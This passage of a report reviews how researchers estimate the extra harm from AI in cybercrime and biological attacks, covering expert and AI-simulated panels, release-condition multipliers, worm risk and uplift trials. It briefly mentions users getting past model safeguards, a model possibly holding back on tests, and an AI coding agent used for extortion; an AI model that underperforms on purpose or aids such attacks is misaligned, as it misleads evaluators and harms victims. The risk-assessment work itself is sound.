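| Number of actors | New gangs could operate without joining an established ransomware service | Reputation and acceptance by such a service are harder to get than technical skill |
| Attempts per actor | AI can automate the most time-consuming technical work | More attacks bring more risk of attention from the police |
| Probability of success | Weaker gangs would improve, and many small companies have poor defences | Established gangs are already skilled, and much depends on the victim's security |
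| Damage per attack | More valuable stolen data could support larger demands and make recovery costlier | Gangs already set demands according to what a company can afford |

The experts were especially unsure whether a model that is good at hacking would also help with ransom negotiations. Some pointed out that the abilities of earlier language models tended to rise together, so a model that was good at programming was usually good at negotiating too. They said this link has weakened because newer training methods concentrate on science and programming. If they are right, hacking benchmarks are becoming a worse indicator of how much a model would help with the parts of a crime that involve dealing with people.

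Experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count of attacks has no upper limit. Estimated harm rose more steeply with BountyBench results than with Cybench results. This may be because BountyBench is the more relevant test, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

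Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some of the ranges are therefore probably too narrow, but the simulation treats them all as equally trustworthy.

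### AI-simulated experts

A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. Other industries have put far more work into expert estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a study of five US nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. SaferAI could not do this for thousands of estimates, so it had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. A second round of answers did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the simulated experts answered only once. One human expert then checked their answers for implausible values.

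Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human experts on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger. The human distribution also had a much longer upper tail, which raises its mean.

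This comparison doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth. Nine volunteers out of 43 may worry more than their colleagues, and five roles played by the same language model can easily make the same mistake. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human ones did, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though they were told that the imagined AI could also do all the easier ones. The tenfold disagreement between the panels over the same scenario probably reflects the real uncertainty better than either panel's own range.

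Lorenz and Fritz (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. With two leading language models simulating the panels, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, including Cybench and BountyBench. The predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. The panels' stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39–80% of cases.

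The panels predicted test scores well. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems, so the panels were relying heavily on what they knew about each system's general strength. Knowing that one system is stronger than another does not help much in judging how many gangs would use it.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran both of SaferAI's studies. Their simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, and the largest differences were again over open-ended counts and distant extrapolations. Lorenz and Fritz traced one consistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the estimates agreed after they reworded it. Some of the disagreement between human and simulated experts may therefore come mainly from how the questions are worded.

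### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs, and the simulated experts attributed it to better personalised emails and quicker research on victims. Estimated harm was higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues call the exact numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

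The figure of seven out of nine also does not apply to cyberattacks as a whole, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. For eight of the scenarios, the only estimates of uplift come from the simulated experts.

The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where estimated harm fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI would cause "operational friction" by misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. That could happen, but the experts also acknowledged that such attackers could limit the problem. The attackers could also stop using a tool that doesn't help them.

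Murray and colleagues suspect that much of the fall is an artefact of the ranges. Many baseline ranges have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the most likely value. The range for the number of ransomware gangs, for example, has a most likely value of 10 and an upper end of 40. The simulated experts often replaced such a range with a narrower, more even one. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so the calculation shows a fall in risk that no simulated expert predicted. The same thing happened to individual factors in several scenarios where the total risk rose, so those increases may be too small.

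To find out which factors were responsible for the changes, the researchers used Shapley values, a method of dividing a total among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share reduces to a simple expression:

share of factor *i* = log(*Uᵢ*/*Bᵢ*) ÷ Σ |log(*Uⱼ*/*Bⱼ*)|

*U* is the factor's mean with AI, *B* is its mean in the baseline, and the sum in the second part is over all the factors. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The finding about attempts needs some caution, because the simulated experts gave much lower estimates than people did for quantities such as this one.

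The researchers also looked for signs that AI lets criminals attack bigger victims. They found no clear evidence of this for ransomware, where the number of gangs attacking small companies grew but the number attacking large ones hardly did. The evidence for electricity networks was mixed.

### Matching a score to a level of difficulty

The experts' curves assume that an AI model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails every harder one. Real models solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones, so an analyst has to convert the actual score into a single cut-off.

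For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 puzzles it attempted. They counted the puzzles it had not attempted as failures, which reduced the figure to 48%, and assumed that it could solve the easiest 48% of the full set. The hardest of these had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes, but the experts had not given estimates for that puzzle. The nearest easier one they had considered took only 11 minutes. The estimate for autumn 2025 is therefore for a weaker AI than the score indicates.

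The conversion for BountyBench is stranger. The best system on record had solved five of the tasks in which an AI must find a vulnerability, a score of 12.5%. In the difficulty ranking, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers added these positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to do the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. This discards the most worrying part of the result, that the system had solved three tasks ranked as much harder. But if the ranking is wrong and those tasks were easy, the experts' curve is based on a poor scale.

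Both scores date from October 2025 or earlier, which is too old to describe the best models. Newer models' near-perfect results on ExploitBench and on AISI's narrow hacking problems suggest that SaferAI's estimates for a saturated benchmark are now more relevant for Cybench-style puzzles. This is less clear for BountyBench, because GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score fell sharply when the vulnerabilities were recent. Saturation also undermines the method, because the curve gives the same estimate for every model that solves all the tasks, and SaferAI's rules would then exclude the benchmark.

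### Which way do the simplifications push?

Some of the assumptions make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can make full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, without safeguards. They could have multiplied the result by the chance of getting such access, but didn't because determined users could still get past the safeguards of leading models. They also hold defences constant because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

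Other assumptions make the estimates too low. Experts give a range for the average damage, which captures rare, enormous losses poorly. The estimates leave out entirely new kinds of attack. They also keep the number of attackers fixed when the chance of success rises, although a more profitable crime would presumably attract more people. And if an AI model's score understates its ability, because the testers tried too little or the model held back, every factor that depends on the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other source of uncertainty if they included it.

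Treating each step as either a success or a failure could make the harm estimate too high or too low. A clumsy break-in may work but leave traces that help defenders later, and a partly successful attack can still be expensive to clean up.

Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out, so the dollar totals deserve little confidence. SaferAI suggests using the results for comparisons, for example to decide which defences to strengthen first. Comparisons are more reliable when the same error affects both sides equally. Comparing a scenario that depends on the number of attacks with one that depends on their quality is therefore less reliable, because the simulated experts handled the two so differently.

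### Asking for the total directly

This calculation would be unnecessary if experts could read a full description of a new AI model and estimate the annual damage directly. A serious argument for this approach is that experts can account for reactions that a fixed multiplication leaves out: a profitable attack attracts imitators, companies spend more on security as losses mount, the easiest victims run out, and governments may intervene. Experts can also use everything known about the AI model, which is much more than two benchmark scores.

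The longer route breaks the estimate into narrow questions, which are easier to think about and make it more likely that everyone has the same attack in mind. In the pilot, experts easily read different assumptions into even a single step. A breakdown also shows where the harm comes from, unlike a single total.

Experts who agree on every factor may still disagree about the total, though, because they disagree about how the factors fit together. SaferAI made that choice for them, so their agreement on the factors can be misleading. The case for asking experts directly about the total is therefore strong when the aim is to know how large the harm will be, but much weaker when the aim is to find out which step of an attack to defend. Asking the same experts both kinds of question would show where the breakdown into factors goes wrong, but SaferAI has not done this in any of its published studies.

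Real losses would be a better check than either. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, something in the model is wrong. One of their ransomware models already predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Even then, it would be hard to say which AI model was responsible, because criminals' tools improve continually. Murray and colleagues also suggest predicting the results of uplift studies, which would be a cleaner test because the researchers control who has access to the AI.

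## How does access to a model change the estimated damage?

SaferAI's estimates assume that every attacker can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities. This is plausible for a model that anyone can download, but not for one that a company offers only to vetted customers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on SaferAI's method and adds a number for the release condition, meaning how a developer makes a model available. Depending on the release condition, its estimates of the added damage from cybercrime for the same model range from less than $10 million to more than $135 billion a year.

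They aim to put AI companies' safety thresholds on a common scale, since one company may define its limit by what a model can do and another by the harm it may cause. They tried the same approach for biological weapons but found too little evidence to calculate a figure.

### How the calculation works

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into pathways, each a type of attack by a certain kind of attacker. For each pathway, the expected annual harm is:

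E[H] = N × P × h

This is SaferAI's formula with the number of attackers and their attempts combined into N, the total attempts per year. P is the probability of success, and h is the average damage per success.

Two more terms turn this into an estimate of the harm that AI adds:

added annual harm = s × q × N₀ × P × h, summed over the pathways

N₀ is the baseline number of attempts, and q is the number of extra attempts AI causes, as a share of that baseline. If q is 0.10, AI causes one extra attempt for every ten that would have happened anyway. P is now the success rate of these extra attempts. The **exposure multiplier**, s, compares the harm under a given release condition with the harm when the public can use the model through an ordinary online interface (an API), for which s is 1. For open weights, s is 2 because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

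For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues break the multiplier down further:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A stands for attackers' access to the model, C for how much of its capability they can use, T for how much work they can put through it, and D for the developer's failure to detect them. L is leakage, such as theft of the model.

The most general form of their model also covers existing attackers who use AI to succeed more often, but their calculation counts only extra attacks. The estimate is therefore too low, because a gang that makes the same number of attempts but succeeds twice as often adds nothing to the total.

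### The $500 billion baseline

Every result is proportional to the baseline, which is the annual cost of cybercrime worldwide. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the nonprofit research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates this cost at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 27 earlier estimates reviewed in the report ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

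For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues start with a UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money. Each affected firm's worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 per firm when averaged over all firms in the country. They multiply this by 3 to include other incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is roughly $200 billion.

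The factor of 3 is a guess. It would be 1 if only the worst incident cost anything, and about 20 if every attack cost the same. The survey also collected cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one very large employer could change the average considerably.

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues start from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which implies an average loss of $49 per person per year from six kinds of online crime. After adjusting for inflation, other crimes and the rest of the world, they arrive at about another $200 billion. Their calculation assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but they list the share for 2024 as 14%, which would make the total larger.

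The remaining $100 billion is half of the world's spending on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that the other half pays for responding to attacks, a cost the business figure already includes. They leave out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and lost business because these are harder to measure.

The $500 billion baseline may include some harm from AI, because the UK survey dates from 2025, when criminals already had language models.

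If the estimate is right, a 20% increase in cybercrime due to AI would add $100 billion a year in losses, a 2% increase would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too poor for anyone to detect such increases directly. Total losses can therefore be used to check risk models, as SaferAI hoped, only if the change is very large. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in who fraud operations hire.

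### A model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from password theft by low-skilled criminals to attacks on whole countries. They assumed this split, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and damages so that the pathways add up to the total.

They then estimate the effect of public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, this model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues use the resulting 60% as the success rate for ransomware and data theft against large companies. For ransomware, they assume 50,000 baseline attempts a year, 10% more with AI, and $4 million in damage per success:

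0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten pathways total $67.9 billion, of which only $18 billion comes from the two that use the test result. Another $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small companies. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates for these crimes themselves. The most sophisticated attackers account for about $0.25 billion.

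The estimate therefore depends little on the capability evaluation. The total would be $55.9 billion for a model that completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, as GPT-5.5 did, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completed it. Taken literally, this means that earlier public models, none of which had completed the attack, could already have been adding almost $50 billion a year in damage.

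The 60% is also doubtful as a success rate for real crime. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps, taken from SaferAI's ransomware study, and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They leave the discrepancy as an open question and keep the 60% test result in the main calculation.

### What each release condition does to the estimate

The table shows the added harm for a model at this level, in billions of dollars per year, using GovAI's central estimate and the two ends of its interval as baselines.

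| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Trusted access (vetted users) | 0.001–0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

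Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference of $1 billion a year. The estimates for the first three release conditions exceed it with every baseline, and those for the last two stay below it. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access to lower the estimate from $67.9 billion to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat this percentage as a target for auditors, not as evidence that any company's safeguards achieve it.

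The multiplier for trusted access is lowest for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting looks so effective in the table because the calculation attributes most of the harm to common crime and assumes that AI hardly helps the most capable attackers. If AI helps them more than that, the table understates the risk of trusted access.

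All the multipliers, the attack volumes and most of the success rates are "author-calibrated priors", meaning the authors' own assumptions. Anterola and colleagues warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The table varies only the baseline, so it cannot show how much the results would change if the multipliers were wrong. The figures are also gross, because the calculation does not subtract any damage AI might prevent by helping defenders.

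### An annual total and a single incident

The $1 billion reference comes from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). In either case, the harm must arise from a single incident.

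New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

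The legal definition does not match the calculation. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes over a year, each causing far less than $1 billion in damage. The law also counts property damage, while GovAI's baseline includes spending on security. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge both differences and use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. A result above $1 billion therefore does not show that a model poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

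The proposed threshold for companies does not use dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on The Last Ones was above zero, given a fixed token budget and number of attempts. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. This requirement has no effect, because the chosen type of interval always meets it after a single success.

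### The worm survey

Another GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), covers something closer to the single large incident that these laws describe. It examines malware that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or locks data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both used leaked exploits (tools for attacking software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed. The study concludes that developing such "elite exploits" is the main obstacle to building a damaging worm.

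Their risk model estimates the chance of at least one major attack instead of counting many small ones. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the probability that the class is capable of an attack by the probability that at least one member is willing to launch one. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, then:

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₅*)] × damage per attack

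The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Access to AI can raise that chance by making more classes capable. Halstead and Righetti find the harm that AI adds by subtracting the result of the same calculation for a world without further AI progress.

They also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts answered a second round that winter. In the first round, respondents estimated the damage from worms in 2026. They then estimated it again, assuming a hypothetical study had found that access to leading models enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. Unless a question specified otherwise, respondents assumed that the models had open weights and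 no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with the AI ability | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
| Expected damage from all worms, baseline | about $15 billion | about $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms, with the AI ability | about $67 billion | about $33 billion |

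Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damages implausible because they are about ten times what the history of major worms suggests. Respondents had assigned probabilities to losses as high as $10 trillion, and even a 0.1% chance of such a loss adds billions to the expected total. The relative increase is more believable than the dollar amounts because the answers to both questions implied a similar increase. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to their risk model, in which the AI ability adds roughly $1–10 billion a year through the first major worm.

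Even the low end of that range is well above the $0.25 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to all attacks by the most sophisticated groups. The studies assume different AI abilities, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the worm study shows how AI could give moderately skilled hackers a weapon that until recently only states could build, and Anterola and colleagues barely account for this in their calculation.

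Respondents also compared open weights with two more cautious policies. One was to keep the model behind an API with safeguards. The other was to give selected software companies and security researchers unrestricted access four months before releasing the weights to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

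Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, because more skilled ones could get around the safeguards or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the vulnerabilities that defenders found. A single exposure multiplier cannot represent the four-month policy, because access changes during the year.

The survey was small, and Halstead and Righetti recruited the experts partly because they were easy to reach. The survey also predates Mythos Preview. The median respondents expected AI to reach the imagined level between 2029 and 2032, but Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model like Mythos Preview would reach it if released as open weights without safeguards. Anthropic at first gave only about 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos Preview.

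### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

Adding up separate pathways ignores the connections between them. For example, a criminal may use a stolen password to start a ransomware attack, but Anterola and colleagues count password theft and ransomware separately. They recommend that a later version use a diagram of causes and effects instead.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) had proposed something similar in January, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They would set risk thresholds with Bayesian networks, the diagrams of connected probabilities that SaferAI uses to combine its estimates. Their review of AI companies' cyber thresholds found that most describe a model's abilities without specifying how harm would follow. Meta's are an exception because they start from outcomes such as widespread fraud. Those of Magic, another AI company, include a tenfold fall in the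 cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking into critical infrastructure.

In their phishing case study, Jackson and colleagues consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the automation of attacks and the number of attempts, as well as countermeasures. Each of these can become one or more variables in the network, and benchmarks and other evaluations provide evidence for the variables' values. They present this as a way to develop thresholds and do not propose a definitive one.

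A network would also make it easier to drop the assumption that unskilled attackers carry out only simple attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. But someone would still have to measure how strongly access affects harm, so a network needs the same missing measurements as a multiplication.

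### Which inputs have data behind them?

The inputs to Anterola and colleagues' calculation differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Input | Effect on the result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline damage | All estimates rise or fall in proportion to it | Surveys and spending figures, scaled up with subjective factors |
| Split among pathways | Determines which attackers cause most of the harm | Assumption, fitted to the baseline total |
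| Extra attack volume | Added harm in each pathway is proportional to it | Assumption |
| Success rate with AI | Six completions in ten instead of none raise the total from $49.9 billion to $67.9 billion | Simulated attacks for two pathways, assumptions for the rest |
| Exposure multipliers | Decide which release conditions stay below $1 billion | Assumption |

The exposure multipliers matter most for a release decision and have the weakest support. To replace them with measurements, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around safeguards or take over other people's accounts, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues say that some of this information may not exist publicly.

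They therefore limit their firm conclusion to public access, where the estimate exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest baseline. The margin is large enough that substantial errors in the other inputs would not change the conclusion. But nobody has measured how many extra attacks a public model causes, so the conclusion is a plausible judgement about criminals' behaviour rather than a result of the capability test.

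## What can tests say about biological risk?

Cybercrime happens every day, so estimates of the damage from hacking can at least start from surveys, police figures and ransom payments, but there is almost no such data for biological attacks. When Anterola and colleagues applied their cybercrime formula to biological weapons, they had no observations for any of its three terms. The number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has seen a sophisticated modern attack succeed from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. With so little data, a wrong estimate of biological risk may never be discovered, whereas recorded losses will eventually contradict a wrong estimate for ransomware.

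Biology also has physical obstacles. A language model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, as in the Zero Energy test, but in laboratory work it mostly advises a person, who still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. If every step of a project must succeed, making the planning easier barely raises the overall chance of success while a physical step remains very unlikely to work. Anterola and colleagues find this only partly reassuring. Some obstacles have several ways around them, so treating each as a single barrier makes success look less likely than it is. Automation is also turning some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help solve.

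In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Such a laboratory reduces the practical skill its users need. But people built AutoDNA, kept it supplied and had to deal with some equipment failures. Turner also points out that the research doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous work with it.

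The closer a test comes to real weapons work, the stronger the reason to keep its questions private, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for Epoch AI. Apart from public benchmarks, the companies described most of their tests too briefly for outsiders to know what they measured. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took a fivefold improvement over a baseline score of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk. That would require a score of 125%, and Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether this was possible because Anthropic had not published the range of the scale.

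Much of the expected harm may come from extremely rare, extremely large events. In the worm survey, a tiny chance of a huge loss added billions to the average, and the same problem arises with deliberately caused pandemics. Clearing a dangerous model could therefore do far more harm than restricting a harmless one.

### From arguments to incidents

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks the available evidence in four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, tests that run entirely on a computer, trials in real laboratories, and actual incidents.

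Theoretical arguments draw on expert interviews, forecasts and the difficulties that made past attackers fail. They are cheap, and they persuaded people to fund better studies, but they cannot convince anyone who doubts that skill in one field carries over to another.

The computer-based tier ranges from multiple-choice exams to long simulated research tasks carried out by an agent. Knowledge tests show whether a model has information that a novice lacks, but agent tests are usually better evidence because they show whether the model can use that information. One agent test, ReproBAIT, measures whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that withholding such tools would offer less protection if agents could rebuild them this way.

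SecureBio points out that computer-based tests can help rule out risks when a model does badly even though testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. A high score is harder to interpret, partly because a model's usefulness can jump suddenly. Coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough for ordinary software work, and nobody knows which biology score, if any, would mark a similar jump.

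Laboratory trials are the most convincing evidence short of a real attack, provided that the participants and tasks match the threat. Even an attack might not be conclusive. SecureBio's author expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, which would make it very hard to prove that AI made the difference.

The tiers also differ in cost, though perhaps by less than SecureBio suggests. SecureBio puts a new benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a trial of adequate size at millions. A researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. The real advantage of a benchmark is that testers can rerun it on every new model. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies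 released four leading models during that time.

### Which questions still separate the models?

By mid-2025, models had nearly saturated most of the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of them. Anterola and colleagues put the best models' score at about 52% in 2026, so scores could still rise.

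An average score treats all questions as equally informative. **Item response theory**, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates the ability of each test taker together with the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the level of difficulty. A question with high discrimination separates models just below that level from models just above it. Even a question on a dangerous-sounding subject cannot separate models if they all answer it correctly.

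The method can also shorten tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 language models' answers to over 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and found that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND used item response theory to find out what new models could do that older ones could not. Many benchmark tasks no longer distinguished the models, but a smaller set still did. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

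This answers the concern that scores are rising only because of easy questions. It doesn't establish that the hard questions measure danger, because item response theory uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ellison and colleagues had to judge the tasks' relevance separately, and only evidence from outside the benchmarks can confirm that judgement.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit participants who resemble the people they are worried about, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The **control group** has only ordinary resources such as internet search, while the other group also has the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more talented than the other. The researchers choose an **outcome measure** in advance, such as completing a set of tasks, and ideally the people who judge the results don't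 know which participants had the model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting the result as a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people with AI did five times as well as the control group. If nobody in the control group succeeds but somebody with AI does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new ability possible. They also want trials to test the model alone, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether people and AI achieved something together or the participants just passed on the model's answers.

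A trial's **statistical power** is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power is lower when a trial has few participants or when nearly all of them fail. A real improvement can then easily look like luck, so a finding of no significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Before researchers describe a model as safe, they should also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits set beforehand.

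In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues think that formal significance tests make little sense in this field, because participants differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps. Such observations are valuable for designing safeguards, but a risk model also needs a success rate, which only a large trial can estimate.

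### Results of the trials

The table shows some of the published results. Those for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier trials.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Written attack plans | 15 teams | *U* = 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI | Written research tasks | 100 | *U* = 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written attack preparations | Not published | *U* = 2.5, significant |
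| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 57 | *U* = 4.16, significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory task | 10 | 4 of 5 succeeded with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 4 of 77 succeeded with AI, 5 of 76 without |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, reports the largest uplift. Participants answered questions from eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical training each worked under only one condition. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four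 benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the tasks were benchmarks, so the study shows that novices using a model can achieve much of its benchmark performance, not that they could use the answers in a laboratory.

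Romero-Severson and colleagues tested this at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the gap was one person. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which further weakens the comparison. In an early version of the study, a chatbot that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

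The main evidence is an eight-week trial run by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that together represented a longer piece of virology work.

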